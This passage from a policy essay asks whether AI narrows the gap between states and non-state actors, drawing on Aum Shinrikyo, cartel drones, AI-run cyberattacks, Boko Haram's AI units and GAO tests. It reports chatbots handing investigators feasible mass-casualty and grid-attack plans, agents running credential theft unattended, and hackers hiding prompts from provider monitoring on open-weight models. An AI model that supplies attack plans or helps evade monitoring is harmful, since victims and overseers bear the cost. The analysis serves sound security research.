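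But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so we can't tell how much of the four years it spent relearning skills. Livermore's early record is better evidence. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it belonged to the same government as Los Alamos and had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests still failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Dennis notes, however, that Livermore was trying out novel designs and materials, which may have contributed to the failures. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. In that case, the need for tacit knowledge would do little to stop a group that had obtained the fissile material.

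In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Alliances and a lack of interest explain part of the difference. A shortage of public knowledge does not explain it, because by 1967 three young physicists had found enough public information to design a bomb.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Very few armed groups will ever have as much money and scientific training as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had come to believe that the cult should bring about the apocalypse, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

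Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes the result as the most extensive biological weapons programme known from any non-state group. The cult released what it had made several times between 1990 and 1993, at targets that included Japan's parliament and an airport. It does not appear to have harmed anyone. Bleek draws on a study for which CNAS (2011), a Washington think tank, had a team under the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig interview cult members, some of them on death row. All five inputs caused the cult trouble:

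| Input | What went wrong in the biological programme |
|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | Members built crude equipment themselves, and much of it worked badly |
| Controlled materials | The cult probably never obtained a harmful strain |
| Tacit knowledge | The chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria |
| Physical testing | The cult went ahead with attacks although its tests gave no sign that the product worked |
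| Undetected organisation | Fear of the police repeatedly interrupted the work, and leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara |

The need for secrecy made some of the other problems worse. The cult avoided ordering from legitimate collections of bacteria, presumably because investigators could have traced the order after an attack. In 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building weapons facilities on the land, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its laboratories. It did so even though Japanese law enforcement was, according to Danzig's team, "remarkably lax". When neighbours once complained about a foul smell from a cult building, the police took samples but did not test them until after the cult's most famous attack.

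In that 1995 attack, the cult released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Together with an earlier attack in Matsumoto, it killed 20 people and made thousands ill, which was far short of an apocalypse. So the same group, with the same money and leadership, failed at biology and partly succeeded at chemistry. Danzig's explanation, in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), is that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult could also buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market.

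Bleek calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it. To illustrate what this implies for AI with invented numbers, suppose a project needs expertise and the other five inputs, and a group has an independent 50 percent chance of securing each. Its chance of securing all six is 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent. If AI makes the expertise certain, the chance doubles to 1 in 32, but the group still fails about 97 percent of the time. If the advice also raises its chances with tacit knowledge and testing to 75 percent each, the overall chance rises to about 7 percent, more than four times the original. AI's effect therefore depends heavily on whether good advice makes the other inputs easier to secure, as well as on how good the advice is.

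Aum's history suggests that expert advice would sometimes help. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the task did, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Competent advice could have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, though not its fear of the police or its members' habit of telling Asahara what he wanted to hear. The cult also returned to biological weapons after each failure, and a group that persistent has several chances to get luckier or get better advice.

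### The prediction about drones

Nuclear and biological weapons are extreme cases. Drones are a more ordinary technology, with a large civilian market and falling prices. Two scholars made a clear prediction about them that can be checked against later events.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) that two constraints would keep drones from giving weak states and armed groups something like an air force, contrary to what many of their colleagues expected. First, designing and making an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a firm cannot easily borrow from other fields. Second, even a country that buys its drones abroad needs an organisation that knows how to use them and infrastructure to support them, such as satellites and command centres.

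According to an earlier abstract of the paper, published by Lawfare, these constraints would hold even if advanced components were cheap and easy to obtain. This is very close to the argument that they would hold even if expert advice were cheap.

The Gillis tested their theory on three types of drone: surveillance drones, unmanned combat aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. France had funded programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones since the late 1990s, but every programme failed, and in 2013 it gave up and decided to buy the American Reaper. Turkey had failed to produce its own version of the Predator, a 20-year-old American design, and Russia could strike only stationary targets.

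Operating the aircraft was no easier. The Diplomat's *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, an excerpt from the paper, says that a single high-end drone needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. The United States had more experience than anyone else and still attributed 40 percent of its drone crashes to human error. In the 2003 Iraq War, the Global Hawk drone flew 3 percent of the surveillance missions and helped find and destroy 40 percent of Iraqi tanks. But it could do this only because satellites carried its pictures to command centres, which passed them to fighter jets.

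In another article for The Diplomat, the Gillis compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains in the early twentieth century without looking at its railway network. They predicted that even if poor countries and non-state actors used drones, this "certainly will not change the distribution of military power". They acknowledged that terrorists did not need sophisticated drones, but argued that mortars and car bombs would be much more cost-effective.

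Six years later, both Gillis took part in a follow-up study, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which examined the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. It found that drones had not favoured the attacker, narrowed the gap between strong and weak, or made close combat unnecessary. Air forces and air defences compete to find each other while staying hidden, and a drone without electronic warfare, artillery and skilled crews to support it is easy to shoot down.

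Calcara and colleagues point out that Azerbaijan, whose victory many commentators had credited to drones, was the stronger side to begin with. Turkey also supplied it with drones, electronic warfare units and skilled troops, and by some accounts Turkish commanders ran the drone campaign. Armenia had only a modest drone fleet and fell back on ballistic missiles, although as the weaker side it might have been expected to turn to drones as a cheap equaliser. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought in the streets while fog kept the drones out of action.

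This is good evidence that drones alone did not level the field, although Calcara and colleagues accept that they multiplied the strength of an army that already had the rest. The same war counts against one part of the 2016 argument, because the Turkish drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were Bayraktar TB2s, made by the industry that had seemed unable to copy the Predator four years earlier. The study also covers only drones with a take-off weight of more than 600 kilograms, which almost no cartel or insurgent group flies.

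### Cheap drones in Mexico and elsewhere

Mexican police seized one of the country's first known armed drones during a traffic stop in October 2017. It was a commercial quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, carrying a home-made explosive. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* (2025), from a Washington think tank, gives the defence ministry's count of drone attacks in the years that followed:

| Period | Recorded drone attacks in Mexico |
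|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

If attacks had continued at the same rate, the total for 2023 would have been more than double that of 2022. Some of the early growth may reflect better recording, but other signs suggest that drones have become routine. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a unit of drone operators with its own insignia. A member of a rival cartel has posed with an anti-drone jammer that sells for about $100,000.

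Most armed groups that fly drones use commercial or home-made models and share what they learn online and in manuals, according to DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky*. In January 2024, a non-state group's drone killed three American service members in Jordan, the first recorded US deaths from an enemy drone, according to Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots*. Colombia recorded its first death from a drone attack, that of a ten-year-old boy, in July 2024. The next month, Mexico's army acknowledged that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, Firstpost reports.

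The Gillis were largely right about large, networked systems. No cartel has anything like a Reaper drone with its satellites and hundreds of ground staff, and groups that get more advanced drones tend to get them from a state. The Gillis were also right that having drones doesn't mean a group can win a war with them. In Mexico and Colombia, drones kill far fewer people than ordinary firearms.

The Gillis were wrong to expect that non-state groups would find the alternatives to drones better value. A cheap quadcopter is good enough for a cartel, which doesn't need to destroy tanks but wants to watch a border patrol, drop a grenade on a rival or frighten a village into leaving. In 2023, about 600 people reportedly fled the town of Nuevo Caracol in the state of Guerrero amid constant drone attacks. The Gillis measured drones against what the US Air Force does with them, so their theory explained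 little about cruder drones used for other purposes. Cheap drones have since proved important in wars between states too. Kempkey and colleagues observe that in Ukraine they have helped to inflict ruinous losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles.

Whether the cartels' drones have shifted the balance of power depends on the kind of power. They have helped the cartels do more damage and coerce people in places where the state was already weak, but they have not enabled a cartel to defeat the Mexican army. Governments are also buying drones and defences of their own, and Colombia has spent $25 million on one American company's equipment to protect its military bases.

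The five inputs also help to explain why this barrier fell so quickly. Companies such as DJI, which CSIS says has about 70 percent of the commercial market, had already paid for the factories and testing needed to sell hobbyists a drone that a beginner can fly. Much of a pilot's tacit knowledge is now in the drone's software, much as the technician's manual skill is now in the DNA-copying machine. The cartels still have no manufacturing base, which is why CSIS recommends cutting off their supply of drones. They avoided the need for capital by buying a finished product, but a group that wants fissile material has no similar market to buy it from.

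## Has AI narrowed the gap in cyberattack?

Hackers mainly need skill, and they face few of the other obstacles that held back Aum Shinrikyo. Their main equipment is a computer, which they can rent by the hour, and they need nothing as scarce or closely guarded as enriched uranium. They can often test an attack in private on a copy of the target's software, as many times as necessary. One person can do the whole job from home, without suppliers or colleagues who might talk to the police.

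This makes cyberattack the most favourable case for the argument that cheap expertise weakens states. Suppose expertise makes up 95 percent of the cost of a break-in (an invented figure). If AI makes expertise ten times cheaper, the cost falls to 0.05 + 0.095, or about 15 percent of the original, and under the simple model about seven times as many actors can afford it.

An AI agent can also do more of the work in a cyberattack than in a laboratory. A chatbot can explain how to grow bacteria, but the user still has to grow them. An agent that writes a program can also run it, read the error message and try again. A beginner's lack of practice matters much less if the agent carries out all the steps.

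### Small groups working at a larger scale

Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers and publishes what it sees every few months. The September 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers attacks from the second quarter of the year. According to SecurityWeek's summary, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the report found that AI lets poorer attackers operate at a scale more typical of larger, better-funded groups, such as those tied to states.

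In the main example, an attacker apparently after money broke into an organisation's cloud computing account. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's login credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents handled errors without an operator. SecurityWeek identifies the attacker as a criminal group called TeamPCP, but other accounts do not name the attacker. The methods were familiar, but CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of how quickly and independently the attack ran.

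In the same quarter, a suspected Chinese espionage group tried without success to use Gemini, Google's AI model, to build a system that would carry out the early stages of a break-in by itself. A criminal had managed something that the state-backed group had not, but Google shut down the accounts and other resources the group was using, so we don't know how far it would have got.

Between September and November, Google saw its first case of hackers using AI to run a whole attack on a real target, from finding the flaw to breaking in. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes their system of AI agents, which studied newly published software fixes, worked out what each one repaired and attacked websites that were still exposed. The victims included French media, entertainment and education sites. Google did not link the hackers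 to any known group or state, but it expected others to copy them because of the "low barrier to entry".

### State-linked and independent hackers

Anthropic makes a bolder claim than Google does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that used its AI model Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and that what now distinguishes state-sponsored hackers from small criminal groups is mainly their intent. These are its main hacking cases:

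| Operators | Link to a state | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Suspected, to Russia | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Unclear | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | None known | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
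| Russian-speaking extortionists | None known | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| One French-speaking political activist | None known | Targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 |

The Chinese-speaking group is hard to classify as a state or non-state actor. It scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but its members aimed their hands-on break-ins mainly at victims inside China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that a government directed it. One of the operators was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company, so the group may have been building a portfolio.

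In nearly all these operations, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. The Russian espionage group picked each target and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine its automated workflows. The Chinese-speaking group's system kept searching for flaws while the group was away, but people developed the system and took over during many of the break-ins. One ShinyHunters affiliate left nearly all the work to agents, which copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

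More automation did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. The agents mainly increased the number of victims one person could handle at once.

The method also spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude against about 30 companies. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, people stepped in at four to six points in each attempt, and only a few attempts succeeded. Less than a year later, Anthropic found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way. Some of them used freely downloadable software that supplies much of the structure the Chinese-backed group had to build.

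Several of these attackers did not pay for the AI they used. The activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, which are codes that charge a program's AI use to someone's account. The extortionists and some ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys once they broke in, which gave them free computing power and made their activity look like the victim's own.

Anthropic's conclusion should be treated with caution. The company chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they don't show how many other hackers tried the same thing and failed. It also sees only people who use Claude. The most careful state hackers have reason to avoid a foreign company's model. Google suspects that one China-linked group, UNC6508, installed open-weight models on cloud systems it had broken into, which would have kept its prompts away from the companies that monitor commercial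 models. Spies and criminals may look alike on Claude partly because the best spies don't use it. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, found that most of the AI use it observed in the first half of the year still added to hackers' existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations.

States are also using AI, so evidence that small groups have improved does not by itself show that the gap has narrowed. Suppose a state has 20 hackers and its rival is one person. If AI does the work of 20 more people for each side, the state's advantage falls from 20 to 1 to about 2 to 1. But if AI makes every hacker ten times as productive, the advantage stays at 20 to 1. Anthropic's cases look more like the first scenario, because agents did work for individuals that used to take a team. That could change if states run far more agents than anyone else can afford.

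### What $100,000 of expertise bought

Few cases show how much skilled work by AI costs, but one from cryptography does. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message, and it was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. One researcher, working with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find it.

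Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts the number of steps needed to break the scheme from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The AI cost nearly $1,700 an hour, which is more than a cryptographer's salary but less than a buyer would otherwise have spent on a team of specialists good enough to find something that two years of review had missed. The buyer could also stop paying after 60 hours. Most individuals could not have funded such a project, but the extortionists in Anthropic's report, who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, could have funded 15 to 25 with a single payment.

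Money alone would not have been enough for work at this level, however, because early access to the best models was also a barrier. Mythos Preview was still unreleased when the results came out (Cryptography Engineering, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, 2026), so Anthropic decided who could use it. The same extortionists tried more than a dozen ways to get into a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos-class model.

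The researcher contributed expertise too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of the prompts. In them, the researcher complains that the models don't try because they assume the problem is impossible. The researcher kept refusing to switch to other targets and demanded a result worth publishing, while a beginner might have believed the model when it gave up.

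Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, on the same day. Checking took longer than discovery. According to The Hacker News (2026), two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that one of the two results was correct. Criminals can often check more easily, because they can see whether an attack on a real website gets them in.

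The HAWK result therefore shows what expertise can cost, but it was not a cyberattack. Neither result affected any system in use, and finding the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it helped defenders.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use AI to look for flaws in their own software, but attackers are looking for the same flaws. Google counts exploited zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Otto reports that attackers exploited an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices, so better detection may explain part of the rise.

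A flaw that a defender finds remains dangerous until someone fixes it. Fixes take time to write and test, and software maintainers may put off repairing a flaw that nobody seems able to exploit.

The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows what can happen as a result. PHP is a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024. The bugs looked worrying, but nobody could use them to break in, so they went unfixed. In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help turn them into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to get into a system. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem. Leaving it unfixed made sense only while exploiting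 it took more skill than anyone was likely to have.

PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws had leaked early. Attackers first tried to exploit them on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

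The mass hacking of websites that people feared mostly did not happen. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. The best-documented successful attack came from a suspected China-linked group. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the group used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers and entered a network affiliated with the US government.

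In this case, easier access to expertise through AI greatly increased the number of attempts but improved the success rate much less, while a group that was probably state-backed gained more from the same flaws. This is only one episode, and less visible break-ins may still come to light. Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. That is hard to answer because the lack of mass attacks could mean either that the danger was small or that the rush to install fixes worked. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so the flaws will remain useful to attackers for some time.

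### What a state can do with access

A state usually wants more than access to a network, and its intelligence service may need to stay there unnoticed for years. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google has traced UNC6508's attacks on North American research organisations back to 2023. Criminals tend to move faster. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours, and another left one of its own servers exposed. The automated attacks that Google reported in November were also fast rather than stealthy, and left obvious traces.

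AI may reduce this difference. When security software detected the Russian espionage group's tools, the group's AI agents rebuilt them until they were no longer detected, and a criminal group could set up something similar. A criminal group would find it harder to match a state's patience. A state can pay hackers for years before they find anything useful, and its own police will not arrest them, whereas a criminal group has to make money and stay out of prison.

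States also know more about whom to attack and why. The Russian group targeted former senior Ukrainian officials and companies that supply parts for military drones. It stole the software development kit for one drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it to learn about the design, components and suppliers. A criminal could sell the same files or demand a ransom, but they are worth much more to Russia because its army is fighting against Ukrainian drones.

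Agents can also help smaller actors collect information. The French-speaking activist built a search engine that combined stolen records with older leaks, tens of millions of entries in all, and used it to identify people connected with a political movement. A few years earlier this would probably have taken a team. But the activist's data came from existing leaks and poorly protected websites. An intelligence service can also use intercepted calls, informants and satellite pictures.

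Equipment matters more in attacks on physical infrastructure than in other cyberattacks. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 carry out attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the researchers' estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 is now well behind the best models, but the researchers had first built software to help it act on the network, and they had a test plant to practise on. Anthropic says that neither it nor the laboratory could have done the experiment alone. A group without a test plant could still attack a real one, but it would have to practise on the target, where a mistake might alert the operators.

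Some hackers may reach physical equipment without any such preparation. ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers at customers' homes. If that was true, they could have disrupted charging, but Anthropic does not report that they did.

The power to coerce is harder to get from a break-in. Extortion can work on companies because a company may decide that paying costs less than a leak. A government will change its policy to satisfy hackers only if it believes that they will then stop, and that they could do worse if it refused. A state can make such a threat more believable because it can follow a cyberattack with sanctions or an army. The activist exposed thousands of people's private data and may well have frightened some of them, but Anthropic reports no resulting change in any party's or government's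 policy.

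## What has AI added to armed groups and weapons work?

Unlike a hacker, who can do nearly all of the work at a keyboard, an armed group has to move fighters, keep its weapons working and survive fighting an army. AI only gives advice on most of these tasks, so its effect depends on what people in the field do with that advice.

For years, most public evidence about armed groups' use of AI came from what the groups posted online, which was largely propaganda. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, based instead on the accounts of former insurgents.

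### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram emerged in the early 2000s. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million. The movement has two main rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), an affiliate of the Islamic State.

In summer 2025 and early 2026, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who said they had begun using AI years earlier (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026).

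They described dedicated AI units in both factions, which ASIS International puts at between five and 20 people each. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that unit members stayed behind the front line, put questions to AI systems and turned the answers into advice for commanders. They also trained commanders and managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up. The tools were publicly available and included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

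Before attacks, the factions used AI to plan, to identify captured equipment and to work out why a weapon had stopped working. For example, they asked it how to get motorcycles across the trenches around fortified bases. They also asked it for tactical advice during operations and used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group lost 60 of the 200 people it sent on one attack, and learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Others said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs and better armed drones.

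The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another former fighter, who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A company that gets bad advice from a chatbot usually loses some time or money, but an armed group's failed experiments can kill its members. The group therefore has more reason to want advice before it tries something, and more to lose if the advice is wrong.

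The factions had outside help. Foreign operatives came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped with problems later. Different jihadist contacts trained JAS. The AI was cheap, but learning to use it well took contact with experienced people, much as al-Qaeda had once needed Hezbollah. A lone attacker can buy the same subscription but does not get the trainers, or a commander who will try out the advice and report back.

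Horowitz's theory predicts that a cheap innovation spreads slowly if a group has to reorganise to use it, but these factions reorganised quickly. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that they had "really institutionalised" AI.

A unit of this kind may also make a group less dependent on a few skilled people. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes how that dependence harmed the Islamic State in Iraq. Its engineers had built increasingly lethal car bombs through years of trial and error. The quality of the bombs fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had died. An AI system can't replace everything such people knew, since much of it was tacit. But it can answer a replacement's questions, and the group can keep using the account if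 that person dies too.

### What the interviews can establish

The study relies on what people remembered, sometimes a year or more after the events. Former members may misjudge how much a new tool helped, or make their old group sound more sophisticated than it was. Some of what they said is harder to doubt, because people from two rival factions described similar units with similar rules about who could use them, which one person's faulty memory would not explain.

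The damage AI added is much harder to estimate. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure the size of AI's contribution, and did not claim that any attack would have been beyond the group without it. The study had no comparison group, such as a similar faction that fought the same army in the same years without AI.

In the story about the 200 fighters, the group lost 60 of them, or 30 percent. If it had sent 20 and lost the same share, six would have died. Its losses would have fallen by 90 percent even if AI had taught it nothing about how to fight. To know whether the group had become more effective, we would need to know what the smaller attacks achieved. Losing 60 people in one attack is also a good reason to change tactics, even without advice from AI.

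Other things changed while armed groups were adopting AI. HSToday reports Juelich's view that AI know-how spread between armed groups along the same routes that had long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics. If a faction fought better after foreign trainers came, the trainers' experience and the faction's drones may explain part of the improvement. Recorded drone strikes were rising at the time, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* puts the increase at 115-fold between 2018 and 2025.

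ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the study, that improvements in several areas "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement would have made possible. Interviews alone cannot establish this, because nobody saw what the factions would have done without AI. Better evidence may exist. Only selected commanders received the training, so a researcher who knew who they were and when they were trained could compare their attacks with those of commanders who did not receive it.

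The study describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable violent non-state actors, so other groups may have done less with the same tools. Most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. AI companies replied to the study that their safeguards had improved significantly since then. ASIS International doubts this, and cites tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 percent of prompts based on real terrorism cases.

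Boko Haram had been fighting a state for well over a decade before it had a chatbot. It already had fighters, weapons and somewhere to operate, so AI did not help it get started. Even if every account in the study is accurate, AI appears only to have made the group somewhat better at what it was already doing. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

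### Why sceptics expect small gains

The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian predicted that AI's effect on terrorism would be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Their CSIS report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, appeared in the same month as Juelich's study.

They argue first that most terrorist groups are cautious. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it first may attract the police. Existing methods also work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group considering a complicated AI project has to compare it with these simpler weapons.

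Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make a bigger difference to propaganda, recruitment and fraud than to attacks. An extremist group once needed translators and a media team to reach people abroad, and AI can now do much of that work. But most propaganda persuades no one, however little it costs to make.

For attacks, they foresee "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Untrained people often fail because they panic, make careless mistakes or get the logistics wrong, and advice does little to prevent these problems. More ambitious operations also need money, experience and members who trust one another. The CSIS report mentions a suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi who, according to Indian investigators, had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives. If the suspect could have learned the same things from YouTube alone, ChatGPT did not make the suspect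 more capable.

Broekaert and Clarke reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. Before Juelich's study came out, they looked at the Islamic State's propaganda and searched the open channels of its main chat server in five languages. They found supporters using AI to make images, songs and news bulletins, and to translate texts. In June 2025, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was shallow, such as asking a chatbot for business ideas like a modest-fashion label.

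Supporters on the chat server also discussed explosives, cyberattacks and code for drones. They suggested that AI could write the drone code, but nobody posted any. Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that such ideas had led to attacks. They describe the group's use of AI so far as an extension of what it already did, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

The two studies looked in different places, which may explain why this seems to conflict with what Juelich heard. An organisation that keeps AI in a closed unit and bars its fighters from using it is unlikely to discuss the results on a server that researchers can read. Broekaert and Clarke acknowledge that they did not see private chats and that many plots never become public. Their essay is good evidence about what online supporters do, but weaker evidence about insurgents in a camp, where Juelich found much more systematic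 use.

Sources disagree less about the size of AI's effect than about its adoption. CSIS expects modest gains, and Vision of Humanity reports that researchers involved in the Boko Haram study also see AI as improving existing tactics rather than creating new forms of terrorism. Sources still disagree about how much modest gains matter. Byman and Subrahmanian say these gains matter most where lone attackers are already a serious threat or where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Boko Haram is an example of the second case.

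In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) thinks AI could matter a great deal. Brian Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and is now co-founder of a company that sells safety tools to AI firms, a commercial interest he declares. He compares AI's effect on violence to its effect on programming, where it has turned mediocre engineers into good ones and let people who can't code build software. He expects AI to similarly enable small groups to strike particular targets from a distance.

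Fishman also thinks terrorists will accept worse technology than an army would. An army that fires an autonomous weapon at the wrong people wastes an expensive system and faces political consequences. A group willing to attack civilians has less reason to care whom it hits, so a weak open-weight model on a cheap drone may be good enough. The Gillis prediction about drones was wrong for much the same reason. But Fishman's claim is also a forecast. In March 2026, he expected such attacks within the next few years.

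Governments can also use AI against these groups. The CSIS report describes systems that transcribe and translate intercepted calls, follow vehicles in satellite and drone images, and look for suspicious patterns in purchases and travel. These help most when the authorities already know whom to watch. Searching a whole population is harder because terrorists are rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, and a system flags 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so the police would have to investigate about a thousand people for each plotter they found.

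### Attack plans within hours

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested what a would-be attacker could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four eventually gave the investigators information for a feasible attack. Two of the plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to obtain.

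The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This makes the result more informative than a test that only counts refusals, because a model can answer a dangerous question incorrectly. The information in the plans was not new, but the chatbots put it together in hours, when it might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

This is uplift in speed. As with cost, the steps that AI does not shorten limit how much time it saves. Suppose a plot takes 20 weeks, four of them spent on research and planning. If AI cuts those four weeks to a day, the plot still takes just over 16 weeks. The saving matters more for simple attacks, where planning is a larger share of the work.

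GAO's tests did not include people doing the same task with only a search engine, so they can't show how much the AI helped. The investigators also had professional experience that many attackers lack, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user. Someone who discusses violence with a chatbot may also be far from carrying out an attack. Broekaert and Clarke describe a case from April 2025 in which Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter who had asked ChatGPT about explosives and written out violent fantasies, but found no imminent plot.

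### Finding people and guiding drones

The GAO tests were about planning. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tested skills that armies and intelligence services normally get from trained analysts and engineers. It compared several of Anthropic's Claude models with open-weight models from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3.

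In one test, models had to work out where 6,000 Flickr photos had been taken. They could not search the web or see the files' location data. The best model, Mythos Preview, placed half of the photos within 37 km of the correct location and nearly a quarter within 1 km.

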